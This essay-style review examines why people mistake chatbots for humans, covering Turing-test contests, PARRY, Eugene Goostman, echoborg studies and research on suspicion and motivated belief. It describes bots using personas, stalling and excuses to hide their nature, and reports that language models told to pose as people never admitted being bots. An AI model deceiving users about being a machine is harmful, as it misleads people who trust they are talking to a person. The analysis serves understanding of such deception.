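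That silence suggests that few users noticed, because even the stranger in Iowa and Julia's admirer Barry voiced suspicions. But they had spent hours or days in conversation, while a forum user may read one comment and move on, or suspect a machine and say nothing. The lack of complaints therefore doesn't show what share of readers noticed, just as a refused friend request doesn't show that the person suspected a bot.

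The numbers for dating are larger, but the evidence is hardly better. According to Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot*, 26 per cent of single Americans in one survey said they used AI to enhance their dating. Some paste a match's messages into a chatbot and send back what it writes, but the figure also includes people who only wanted advice, so it doesn't show how many people do this covertly. Even when someone sends a chatbot's words as their own, there is a person at the other end, and the recipient is mistaken only about who wrote the message. The magazine found no studies of whether such people get more dates.

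In another survey it cites, six in ten users of dating apps believed that they had come across at least one conversation written by AI, but nobody checked whether they were right. Some may have mistaken a person for a chatbot, and others may have talked to a chatbot without noticing.

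## How much depends on not expecting a machine?

The stranger in Iowa kept talking to MGonz long after telling it that it sounded like a robot. In 1989 he had almost no reason to expect a program at the other end of a BITNET conversation, and someone in that position can weigh the evidence correctly and still be fooled.

### Why one strange remark is not enough

Suppose that of every 1,000 correspondents, 999 are people and one is a program. The program always makes a certain kind of strange remark, while only one person in 100 makes such a remark. About ten people and the one program will then make it, so anyone who receives it should still think the sender is about ten times more likely to be a person than a program.

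Bayes's rule is the general form of this calculation. It multiplies the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence comes in, by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Here the prior odds are 999 to 1 for a human and the remark is 100 times likelier from a program, so the odds fall to 999 to 100, or about 10 to 1 for a human. In a two-party test where half the witnesses are programs, the prior odds are even, so the same remark leaves odds of 100 to 1 for a program. Both people reason soundly, but the judge is almost certain that she is talking to a program, while the unsuspecting correspondent is about 91 per cent sure that he is talking to a person.

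This explains a brief deception better than a long one. A second remark of the same strength should bring the odds that the sender is human down to about 1 to 10, and MGonz repeated itself far more often than that. But repetitions count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Suppose the strange remark is a repeated phrase, and the ten people who send it all repeat themselves habitually, because they are joking or have stored their phrases. If they repeat themselves as reliably as the program does, further repetitions leave the odds at 10 to 1. The stranger had settled on such a theory. To learn more, he needed a question that a person with stored phrases would answer and a program could not.

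### Suspicion that needs a trigger

The Bayesian account assumes that people give at least a small probability to the idea that they are talking to a program, but many have probably never considered it. In *Truth Default Theory*, the communication researcher Levine argues that people believe others unless something makes them suspicious, and that until then the possibility of deception doesn't come to mind. He thinks this default serves people well, because most people are honest most of the time and communication depends on trust.

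Ordinary lie-detection experiments can't show the default, because the researchers ask participants who is lying and so raise the possibility themselves. Levine's *When to believe lies* reports that people in hundreds of these experiments are right 54 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) expects that without such a prompt people detect almost no lies as they hear them. His favourite example is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as another participant. Researchers who use confederates know that real participants almost never suspect them. This deception is about who somebody is, so it is closer to the case of a hidden program than a lie about a fact is.

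*A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) describes how the psychologist Stanley Milgram supplied the answers while teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children. The children repeated his words as they heard them, and the teachers all seemed to take the interviews at face value.

The two accounts differ on what happens to small clues. For a Bayesian, they add up even if none is convincing alone. If Levine is right, clues too weak to trigger suspicion may have no effect. Lara fits his theory rather well, since she had noticed good clues about Julia but apparently did not think of a bot until after Foner's interview. Barry and the stranger in Iowa fit it less well, since both raised the possibility of a machine and kept talking.

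Levine answers this by distinguishing the default from truth bias, a tendency to judge messages honest even while considering that they may not be. In a 1990 experiment, he and Steve McCornack found that warning people about deception reduced their truth bias but didn't remove it. Later work showed that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Warned judges in Turing tests may similarly catch more programs but reject more people, which may be partly why Jones and Bergen's judges took so many real people for machines.

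An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by telling people that one in 1,000 of their correspondents is a program. A Bayesian who already believed this would learn nothing and behave as before. On Levine's account, the warning might still help just by reminding people of programs.

The psychologist Street (2015), in *ALIED*, objects that the theory is hard to test because its list of triggers is open-ended. Researchers can call anything that comes before a moment of suspicion a trigger afterwards. This is easy to do with Lara's interview, and nobody can show that she would have missed the repeated questions otherwise.

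Street also doubts that belief is a fixed default. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, lean towards disbelief, and in some experiments people disbelieved as quickly and easily as they believed. When researchers let participants say they were unsure, the bias towards truth shrank. Street concludes that people with little evidence about a statement make a sensible guess from what usually happens in that situation. A later experiment supports him. When a speaker's behaviour was uninformative, participants leaned towards what they had heard about whether most speakers were honest, and they relied on this less as the behaviour became more informative. This is close to the Bayesian account, with the usual behaviour of speakers as the prior. Levine, however, says he has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data.

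Another objection is that people may be more sceptical online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But studies like these generally ask people to judge whether something is true, and Levine would count that question as a trigger for suspicion, so they don't show much about someone who opens a chat window expecting a person.

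The dispute matters mostly for how a hidden program's deception ends. Levine, Street and Bayes's rule all give reason to expect that an unwarned person will start by assuming the other party is human.

### MGonz with the surprise removed

In late 1998 Tom Doris put the original MGonz script on a web page where every user knew from the start that it was a program, which created something close to a natural experiment. Humphrys prints an exchange in which one of these users typed "you are simply responding to stimuli" three times. Each time, MGonz replied with a different retort containing the phrase, one of which was a question about whether it was a crime. The user then called MGonz a defective program.

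The stranger in Iowa had triggered the same rule. When he insulted MGonz in a sentence that began "you are", it denied the insult and called him an insulting person. The reply happened to fit, and he went on arguing. The web user had typed the sentence to test the program, so the reply could only confirm that it was a program, which he or she already knew.

Humphrys concedes that some users who knew MGonz was a program still let it provoke them. On another web version, by Dave O'Connor, a user who wanted material for a newspaper column called MGonz a rude robot. Another asked several times why it had brought up the user's feet. A third called it very nice, then took this back when it was rude. But Humphrys says that conversations of an hour and a half "just don't happen" when people know. His own friends, most of whom had been told about MGonz in 1989, messed around with it for a while and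 got bored.

The comparison is suggestive, but the warning was not the only difference. The web users had gone looking for a chatbot, probably for amusement, while the stranger had been looking for a person. Humphrys also chose the excerpts, gave no figures for how long the web conversations lasted, and left out his friends' conversations because they were too boring. Most of the people known to have met MGonz without warning soon backed off, so surprise alone was not enough to keep someone talking.

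A cleaner experiment would change only who people believe is at the other end. University of Twente's *Interrogation computers work ... if you believe they are human controlled* describes one. Researchers told participants either to always lie or to always tell the truth, and an on-screen character then interrogated them. Some participants believed that a person controlled the character, and others that a computer did. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. It differed clearly between liars and truth-tellers among those who believed a person was in control, but not among those who believed a computer was.

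Elze Ufkes, one of the researchers, calls the work exploratory, and sweating doesn't measure whether people judge someone to be human. But the result agrees with Humphrys's guess about his own program. He thinks a man gets angry at questions about his sex life only if he believes a person is asking, and would treat them as a game if he knew they came from a program.

### Conversations with an echoborg

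Corti and Gillespie studied a situation closer to that of the people whom simple bots have fooled. In three experiments at the London School of Economics, participants talked for ten minutes with a chatbot, usually Cleverbot, which builds its replies from past conversations with people on the internet. Some participants read the replies on a screen. Others heard them from a young woman, called an "echoborg", who repeated the chatbot's words aloud. In the second and third experiments, participants did not know that she was receiving messages through a hidden earpiece.

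The researchers told participants something different in each experiment.

| What participants were told | What was counted | Replies on a screen | Replies spoken by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two witnesses is a chatbot | Picked the chatbot as the human | 0 of 21 | 2 of 20 |
| The words come from a chatbot, or from a person imitating one | Decided that a person was imitating a chatbot | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
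| This is a study of how strangers talk | Did not report sensing a program | 7 of 21 | 17 of 20 |

In the first experiment, a three-party test, the warned judges who read the replies on a screen made no mistakes. In the third experiment, a third of the unwarned people who read from a screen did not report sensing a program. The missing warning is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the judges in the first experiment also had a real person to compare with the chatbot, and the third experiment used two additional chatbots, Mitsuku and Rose. Corti and Gillespie also did not assign people at random to be warned or unwarned. Only 21 people read from a screen in the third experiment, so the true share who would miss the program could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 55 per cent. Warnings do not always work as well as they did in the first experiment, since some of Jones and Bergen's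 judges thought ELIZA was too poor to be a modern AI.

More surprisingly, the other two-thirds (14 of 21 people) said in an interview that they felt they had spoken to a computer program or robot, before the researcher had mentioned that possibility. They had expected another research participant but changed their minds within ten minutes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that simple bots succeed only because nobody is looking for them. But the participants knew they were in a psychology study, so they may have been more likely to suspect a trick than people chatting at home.

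The second experiment shows that a warning can also help the program. Everybody knew that a chatbot might have written the words, but 11 of the 30 people who read them on a screen still decided that a person had. The researchers had made strange remarks nearly useless as evidence of a machine, because a person imitating a chatbot would make them too. Corti and Gillespie conclude that it is fairly easy to get a chatbot accepted as human if one can choose what people are told beforehand.

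### An avatar and a quiet classmate

Other experiments without a warning found much less suspicion. Gilbert and Forney (2015), in *Can avatars pass the Turing test?*, used a chatbot to run an avatar in the virtual world Second Life. Of the 50 people who talked to it, 39 (78 per cent) did not identify it as a bot. David of the technology company Daden wrote in a forum post, *78% “pass” rate in a modified version of the Turing Test*, that Daden had proposed the test in 2009 and supplied the chatbot engine, while Loyola Marymount University designed and ran the test. Someone replied that the percentage should always come with a note that participants did not know a bot was possible, because people who don't know this have no reason to interrogate the avatar. It would also help to know how often people in Second Life mistake a human-controlled avatar for a bot.

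At the University of Worcester, groups of students worked on problems in online chat sessions, and each group included an unannounced chatbot. No student volunteered that a chatbot was present, although the students generally saw it as the least engaged member of the group. *Cyber Enigmas?* (Savin-Baden, Bhakta and Burden, 2016) distinguishes between passive detection, in which students have to raise the matter themselves, and active detection. The Worcester result is for passive detection, so a student who privately wondered about the chatbot but said nothing would count as fooled.

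The share of unwarned people who failed to report a program therefore ranges from 33 per cent for chatbot replies on a screen in London to 78 per cent in Second Life and 100 per cent in Worcester. Part of the spread must come from how the researchers asked. Corti and Gillespie interviewed each participant and asked about suspicions, which gave people a chance to voice them that the Worcester students did not have. The conversations also differed, since someone alone with a chatbot for ten minutes has to deal with every odd reply, but a student in a group can ignore them and talk to the other people.

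### What expectation leaves unexplained

In Corti and Gillespie's third experiment, 14 of 21 people sensed a program when they read its words on a screen, but only 3 of 20 did when a woman sat opposite them and spoke the words. The lack of warning can't explain this difference, because neither group was warned and both had the same instructions.

The people who met her did notice that something was wrong. Fifteen of the 20 suspected she was acting or giving scripted replies. Some thought the study was about how people talk to someone who is very shy or has a condition such as autism, much as Lara had wondered about Julia. *The Body That Speaks*, a later paper on the method, says participants tended to see echoborgs as acting or as having a personality disorder such as social anxiety. They could hardly doubt that the woman in front of them was human, so they looked for a human explanation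 of what she said.

Taking her for an ordinary person did not make them like the conversation more. On a ten-point scale of how human-like she seemed, they gave her an average of 2.7. The judges in the first experiment, who knew that one of the two speakers was repeating a chatbot's words, gave that speaker 4.05. The experiments differed in other ways too, but Corti and Gillespie suggest that people who meet someone face to face expect more understanding and are more disappointed when they don't get it. Participants in the third experiment were also less comfortable with her than with the screen (3.44 against 5.52 out of ten). Expecting a person can therefore make a program's failures seem worse, even though it keeps people from realising that a program is responsible for them.

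None of these participants had much reason to care who was at the other end. They talked to a stranger for ten minutes because a researcher had asked them to, whereas Barry was courting Julia and Epstein hoped to meet Ivana.

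## Which settings and personas hide a program's weaknesses?

The people in London who sat opposite an echoborg had to find their own explanations for her strange replies, and some decided she was very shy or acting. A programmer can supply an explanation in advance by giving the program a persona. If it presents itself as a child, a foreigner or a psychiatric patient, many of its mistakes are ones such a person would make.

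In Bayes's rule, expecting a person changes the prior odds, and a persona changes the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, where half the witnesses are programs, one strange remark made the judge almost certain that she was talking to a program, because only one person in 100 would make it. Now suppose the program claims to belong to a group in which half the people talk like that. The program is then only twice as likely as a member of that group to make the remark, so the judge should be only 67 per cent sure, even though the program is no better than before.

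In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program that imitated a paranoid patient.

### Psychiatrists and the paranoid program

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford described PARRY, a program that went a little further than ELIZA, in 1971. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains how it worked. PARRY matched each sentence against patterns for hostile, friendly and neutral remarks, and kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised the anger score and a threat raised the fear score. It then picked a ready-made reply that suited the topic and the three scores. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or brought up a new one, as a patient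 who distrusts his doctor might.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a paranoid patient by teletype. The researchers told the psychiatrists that they would be interviewing hospital patients and that the teletype was there to remove cues such as tone of voice. They did not mention a program because, as Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) explain in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, a judge who knows about a program asks questions designed to expose it. Some interviewers still suspected that the computer was doing more than passing messages. A member of the team also helped PARRY by correcting the interviewers' spelling before the program received their sentences, whereas the patients had to read them as typed.

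The team then sent pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 per cent) were right. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 of 67 right (48 per cent).

Nobody in this experiment could question the program while knowing that one was present. The interviewers did not know, and the readers, who did, had only the questions that an unsuspecting doctor had chosen to ask. Colby and Hilf admit that PARRY would not have passed if experts in both fields had done the interviewing. The sample was also small, at 41 replies, so the true share of psychiatrists who could pick out the program might be as high as 66 per cent.

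A later experiment shows how little the result depended on PARRY's model of paranoia. Colby and Hilf's *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973) describes RANDOM-PARRY, a version that printed PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer said. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of patients, 34 (49 per cent) correctly told them apart. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter on the same experiments, says that when a random model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak".

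The psychiatrists could see that something was wrong, however. When the team asked others to rate the replies on separate scales, PARRY averaged about 2.2 for failing to understand language, while the patients averaged 0.7. PARRY also seemed more bizarre than the patients. But a reader who noticed these clues still had to decide whether they were signs of a program or an illness. Three clinicians who tried early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage instead of paranoia, which Colby and colleagues traced to the program's trouble understanding what people typed.

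Weizenbaum thought the method proved nothing. In a spoof that Shieber quotes, he announced a model of infantile autism that responded to nothing, and so would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

### Whimsy and Shakespeare in Boston

The psychiatrists at least compared PARRY with people who had the same diagnosis. In the first Loebner contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, every entrant could choose its own subject. The organisers thought no program had any chance in an unrestricted Turing test, so they limited each witness, human or machine, to a single topic and required the judges to keep to it. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

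Shieber, who was a referee, describes how the committee and the referees tried to work out what this meant. One suggestion was to allow anything a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether there were any zoos in Washington but not whether Washington was bigger than a breadbasket.

The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computing. They talked to six programs and two people. Two more people were due to take part, but their equipment failed. The repairs took so long that the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet journalists' deadlines.

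Joseph Weintraub's program won with "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges rated it human. Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style of talking, not a topic. When one judge complained that the program was being difficult and added "aren't you?", it swapped the pronouns and asked why the judge thought it was "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i". This reply would have been an obvious failure from a program that was supposed to discuss burgundy, but a whimsical talker could have been joking.

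Two judges also took Colby's new entry, which talked about unhappy relationships, for a human, and one did so for a program that imitated a seven-year-old. The programs that talked about burgundy, dry martinis and small talk fooled nobody. The first three programs therefore received all eight "human" verdicts, out of a possible 30 for those three. The two groups differed in more than topic, however. The small-talk program appears to have been Julia, which, according to Foner, told a judge that it was one year and ten months old. Its author later added a "contest mode" that added 19 years to the age it gave.

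The scoring rules may also have produced one or two of the eight mistakes. Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between machines and people, knowing that there were at least two of each. Since only two people took part, a judge who placed one of them among the machines had to place a program among the people to reach two. Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced a judge to misclassify a program in only two cases.

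Three judges mistook a person, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one judge decided that no human would know as much about him as she did. Judges did not hold nonsense against Weintraub's program in the same way, because its topic had led them to expect it.

At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it. Shieber told him this was against the rules. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which was also against the rules. Some newer evidence supports his first idea. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that the most accurate judges were those who typed something strange or tried standard tricks for overriding a model's instructions.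 Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the questions helped or whether better judges happened to ask them.

### A boy who would not give his weight

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, took part in tests at the Royal Society in London. The organisers said it had convinced 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human, and announced that a machine had passed the Turing test.

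*Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) prints one of the ten conversations behind that figure. The judge, an expert on robotics, asked Eugene how heavy it was. It replied that its grandfather had taught it not to give away information about itself. When he asked about its qualifications, it said it was not going to tell him. An adult who answered like this would seem evasive, but a boy of 13 might just be cheeky, and he would have few qualifications to list. The human witness in the same test gave short, plain answers, and the judge decided both witnesses were human.

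Judges could mark both witnesses in a pair as human, or say they were unsure, even though the organisers had told them that one of the two was a machine. Eugene's 33 per cent is therefore not a win rate and cannot be compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Warwick and Shah also count "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine, so a judge who was unsure still added to Eugene's score.

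Another objection is that the judges had only five minutes to question both witnesses. This judge managed six short questions to each. The organisers chose five minutes because Turing had mentioned it and because they thought the programs of the time were not ready for longer tests. They took the disputed pass mark of 30 per cent from the same sentence of Turing's.

Eugene's persona is probably the most serious problem. A judge cannot fairly expect a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language to know much or write well, so most questions about knowledge and most mistakes in English do little to help the judge tell the program from a person. Even if every judge had taken Eugene for a boy, this would have shown only that the program could pass for someone they expected little from.

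Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London objected on different grounds, saying that the test could not have been passed because AI was still very far from human level. Warwick and Shah reply that passing has nothing to do with human-like intelligence and shows only that a machine can fool some people in a short conversation. Their reply is reasonable, but it also concedes most of what made the announcement newsworthy.

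None of these contests shows how much a persona adds, because no program competed both with and without one. Jones and Bergen made that comparison with language models, in a five-minute test where a judge talked to a person and a machine and had to choose which was human. With a minimal prompt, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 36 per cent of the time. When the prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, that rose to 73 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from the persona excusing weak answers, as PARRY's did, since nobody expects long and careful answers from such a person. But the prompt also changed what the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the excuse and how much from better imitation. This is less of a problem with simple bots, because they make most of the same mistakes whatever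 the persona.

| Failure | Persona that excuses it | Program | What a judge can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non sequitur | Paranoid patient | PARRY | He is avoiding the question |
| Non sequitur | Whimsical talker | Weintraub's program | It is a joke |
| Repetition | Sports fan with one subject | Julia | She is a bore |
| Repetition | Rude student | MGonz | He enjoys his insults |
| Ignorance | Child | Eugene Goostman | He hasn't learnt that yet |
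| Bad grammar | Foreigner | Eugene Goostman, Ivana | English isn't his or her first language |

### What the listener adds

A persona works only if people use it to make sense of what the program prints, and they readily do this out of conversational habit. People take each other's remarks as contributions to a shared purpose, an assumption the philosopher Paul Grice called the cooperative principle. When a remark does not seem to fit, they look for a meaning that would make it fit. For example, if a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver assumes that the garage is open and sells petrol. The passer-by has said neither, but the remark would otherwise be pointless.

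One of the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY did this aloud, in comments the researchers recorded. PARRY had brought up the underworld, and the psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid it. The program printed NO ONE HAS ANY POWER OVER GANGSTERS. The psychiatrist correctly noted that this was a non sequitur. The program had failed to answer a simple question, but he suggested that the patient might have become so defensive about the underworld that he had decided not to answer directly. He rated this reply only 2 out of 9 for paranoia but left his rating of the patient as a whole at 9.

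A judge who looks for the meaning behind an irrelevant answer is being reasonable. Someone who gave up on every speaker after one such answer would have great trouble talking to people, and a psychiatrist who did so would have to give up on many patients. The habit misleads people when they talk to a simple bot, because there is no intended meaning to find. The conversation may seem better to a more imaginative listener, which helps explain why expertise in psychiatry did not protect the judges from being fooled.

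In informal experiments, Colby and colleagues found that when a human witness joked or was sarcastic instead of answering candidly, ordinary judges could not distinguish him from a program that understood little. Judges who rely on cooperative answers to recognise people therefore need the human witnesses to cooperate. The 1991 "trickery or guile" rule made this worse by requiring judges to cooperate too, treating each witness as a person while deciding whether it was one.

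### Little time, slow replies and private channels

Some weaknesses, such as repetition, take time to show. A program with twenty good replies may get through a short test without repeating any. The 1991 judges had seven minutes, and in the three exchanges that Shieber prints, Weintraub's program took 61 to 85 seconds to reply. At that pace, the conversation has room for about five or six replies, even if the judge types instantly.

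The benefit of extra time is less clear. In their five-minute tests, Jones and Bergen found that judges were more accurate in longer games against Meta's language model LLaMa, but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. The ELIZA result probably arose because judges could end a game early and had little reason to continue once they recognised the program, not because ELIZA became more convincing.

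Slow replies use up the test's time and also hide the program's speed. Julia's speed first made Barry suspicious, and Eugene's could have helped its judge too. When the judge asked the two witnesses their age, Eugene produced a seven-word sentence after three seconds, while the human took 19 seconds to type "26". Colby's team removed part of this evidence by having a computer collect each message and print it at an even pace, whether it came from a patient or from PARRY. Jones and Bergen delayed their models' replies according to message length.

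An unreliable or crowded channel gives a program more excuses for not understanding. When Julia could not make sense of a message, one of its stock replies was "Could you say that again, it scrolled off my screen." Barry received this reply after inviting Julia to his room. It was plausible on a mud, where everyone's remarks moved up the same screen and the busiest room Julia had recorded had about ten messages a minute. It would have sounded odd in a quiet two-person conversation. Because the excuse blamed the equipment, the other player had no reason to think less of Julia, and it persuaded him to rephrase his message in words the program might recognise.

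A crowd can also expose a program, because other people may know what it is. One new player who spent two or three hours with Julia told Foner that about half of the players she met had warned her that it was artificial. Barry learnt about macros only when he asked a room full of people. Players could also exchange whispers with Julia that nobody else saw. Private messages prevent such warnings and stop people from comparing their conversations and finding that the program tells everyone the same things. MGonz and Ivana both had this advantage.

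### What the designer of a test can change

In ordinary life, the person who releases a bot often chooses most of these conditions, and nobody represents the people who will talk to it. In a test, the designer sets nearly all of them, including how long the conversations last, whether replies arrive at a natural speed, what the judges know and what they may ask. She can let the judges choose the topic and require them to pick one witness as the human. The judges partly decide for themselves whether to interpret strange replies charitably, but she can at least avoid instructing them to do so.

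The entrant usually chooses the persona, so it is harder for the test's designer to control. The designer might choose human witnesses who match the persona, as Colby's team did, but these people make some of the same mistakes as the program, which makes the persona a more convincing excuse. If the persona is a child and the witnesses are ordinary adults, the judge has to compare an adult with a supposed child, and childish answers do not prove that a witness is a machine. The designer could also forbid unusual personas. Otherwise, the judges need enough time and freedom to look for failures that the persona does not explain. For example, a 13-year-old from Ukraine may know little about the world and write poor English, but he should be able to remember what the judge told him two minutes earlier.

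## Do people believe because they want to?

Epstein partly blamed himself for the four months he spent writing to Ivana. He wrote that he was not thinking clearly because he "had wanted to believe" that a beautiful young woman cared about him. But he also attributed his mistake to clever programming and to her poor English, which lowered his expectations.

A victim's later explanation is weak evidence of what fooled him. Epstein blamed infatuation after he had decided that Ivana was a program and needed a reason for having missed it. For an expert on chatbots, infatuation may be less embarrassing than incompetence. His account also doesn't compare him with men who were harder to fool. Nearly everyone who writes to a stranger on a dating site hopes the stranger is real, including any men who saw through Ivana in a week. Desire can explain why Epstein was fooled for longer only if he wanted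 her to be real more than they did.

Organised fraudsters seem to think that some people are keener to believe than others. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which workers write affectionate messages for weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. The workers screen their targets for money and for signs such as loneliness, and drop the unpromising ones. They lose time and money if they choose badly, so their screening is some evidence that wanting to believe matters. The screening also makes surveys of victims hard to interpret. If scammers drop people who aren't lonely, the victims will be lonelier than average even if loneliness makes nobody easier to fool.

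### What wanting to believe could mean

Wanting to believe something might lower the standard of evidence a person applies to it. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* distinguishes between people who cannot tell true claims from false ones and people who can but accept claims too readily. When judging bots, a person with a lower standard should call more programs human, and should also correctly identify more people as human.

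Some of what looks like a lower standard may not involve a false belief. Suppose a man thinks that finding a real partner would be worth 20 times what he loses by writing to a program. It makes sense for him to keep writing as long as the chance that his correspondent is real is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. He could be 90 per cent sure that she is a program and still sensibly send another letter. Anyone reading the letters would see someone who looked much like a man who had been fooled.

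A wish might instead keep people from asking questions that would expose the bot. Hopeful people would then ask fewer such questions, but they would spot the program as easily as anyone else when reading a conversation where someone else had asked those questions. Epstein's case fits this fairly well, since he could easily have sent his line of random letters in the first week. But people have no reason to test for a program, whatever they want, if it has never occurred to them that they might be talking to one.

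Wanting to believe doesn't explain Barry's case well. He kept asking Julia about its speed but accepted bad answers, which looks more like a low standard of evidence. Even blunt questions may not help much. Gressel and colleagues told three language models to pose as a person and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. The models never admitted to being bots. Scammers also try to prevent questions. One trafficking survivor had to pose as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade chosen partly because most men wouldn't ask for details.

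Another possibility is that any strong emotion takes up attention, whether or not the person wants the other party to be human. Anger should then have the same effect as love, and emotional judges should make more mistakes of both kinds, taking programs for people and people for programs. This would explain the vice president and the stranger in Iowa, who were furious and had nothing obvious to gain from believing their opponent was human.

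But research on political misinformation suggests that the kind of emotion matters. Wischnewski's dissertation reviews this work and describes an experiment that made some people angry and others anxious. The angry people were more likely to believe false claims that suited their views. In two other studies, anger contributed strongly to biased reasoning, enthusiasm less, and anxiety not at all. One theory is that anxious people search more carefully, while angry people fall back on what they already think. If so, anger could have kept the stranger arguing with the person he had assumed was there, but a frightened man might have looked more closely.

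### Loneliness and humanlike machines

Many psychologists have studied whether lonely people see more humanity in machines. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that people who lack human company compensate by treating gadgets and animals as humanlike, or by believing more strongly in agents such as God. Their three studies supported this, both for chronically lonely people and for people the researchers had made to feel lonely.

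The correlation between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism has not replicated well. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) tested it on 885 Americans and found weak to no support. A sample that size should measure a correlation near zero to within about 0.07, so the study should have detected a strong relationship. In *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024) calls the result a non-replication and adds that later attempts to induce loneliness had produced mixed results.

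The failed replication has its own weakness. The team's *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* mentions floor responses, meaning that many participants gave the lowest possible ratings. If hardly anyone thinks a gadget has a mind, the questionnaire can't show much about who is more inclined to think so. Still, a study described in PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (2023) found almost the reverse of the original claim. People made to feel socially connected anthropomorphized robots more than a control group did, while people made to feel disconnected did so about as much as the controls.

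Perhaps studies should measure the desire for company rather than loneliness. A lonely person may have given up on company or come to distrust people, and someone with many friends may still badly want to talk. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, measured loneliness and the desire for company separately. They asked some participants to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and others to play word games. In the Replika group, 78 people finished the study.

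How lonely people were on the first day had almost no correlation with how humanlike they later found the chatbot (0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their desire to connect, which the researchers measured by asking whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company right now, had a correlation of 0.40. With 78 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.57. In the word-game group, the same desire had a correlation of only 0.07 with how humanlike people found the games, so people who wanted company were not simply rating everything higher. But Guingrich and Graziano could not assign people to want company, so something else about those people may explain their higher ratings of the chatbot.

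### Missing a program that one knows is a program

The participants who used Replika knew they were talking to a chatbot, and nobody in the gadget studies mistook a gadget for a person. These studies are therefore about the ELIZA effect, and they provide little evidence on whether wanting company makes people mistake a program for a human.

People may not have to be fooled by a program to grow attached to it. Foner first heard of Julia from Linda Julien, an experienced programmer and mud player. She told him that Julia had been offline for months, and added, "You know, I really miss her." Foner says she had no illusions about what Julia was, but did not talk about it as she would about a lost pair of pliers. She could miss the program without believing anything false about it, just as Weizenbaum's secretary could want privacy with ELIZA.

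Lara reacted differently. She had felt compassion for Julia while she thought it was a person. Once she knew it was a bot, she was curious and a little frightened, and she enjoyed testing its knowledge against her own. But she told Foner that she wouldn't try to become real friends with an "it", because it could not become attached to her and the effort would be wasted. She wanted the person at the other end to be aware of her feelings.

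These cases suggest that people who want courtship have a reason to believe a bot is human, while people who want company don't have much of one. Julien liked having Julia around, and a program could provide that. Barry wanted to meet a woman and have sex with her, and Epstein wanted a woman who cared about him, which were possible only if the woman existed. An experiment on motivated belief needs participants who would lose something by learning the truth, and loneliness questionnaires don't identify them.

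### Partisans who would rather see a bot

Political partisans have a mild stake in whether a writer is a person or a machine. They can dismiss an opponent's argument more easily if a machine wrote it, and they welcome support for their own side more if it comes from real people.

Wischnewski and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree?*, asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts were bots. They expected people to see bots in ambiguous accounts they disagreed with, but found this only in a subgroup and, according to *You are a Bot!* (2023), otherwise had to reject the hypothesis. The University of Duisburg-Essen's press release (2021) states the result more strongly, saying that supporters of the Democratic president tended to be suspicious of Republican content and vice versa. It also reports that participants who could use bot-detection software mostly used it to confirm an opinion they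 had already formed. This bears on the idea that people's wishes affect which questions they ask, because these participants apparently didn't run the test to find out whether they were wrong.

The clearest evidence comes from *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023). In one experiment, 498 Americans rated tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Half the tweets came from a Russian propaganda operation and half from ordinary users on the same dates. The researchers count the Russian tweets as bot tweets, although the operation was known for employing people to write posts.

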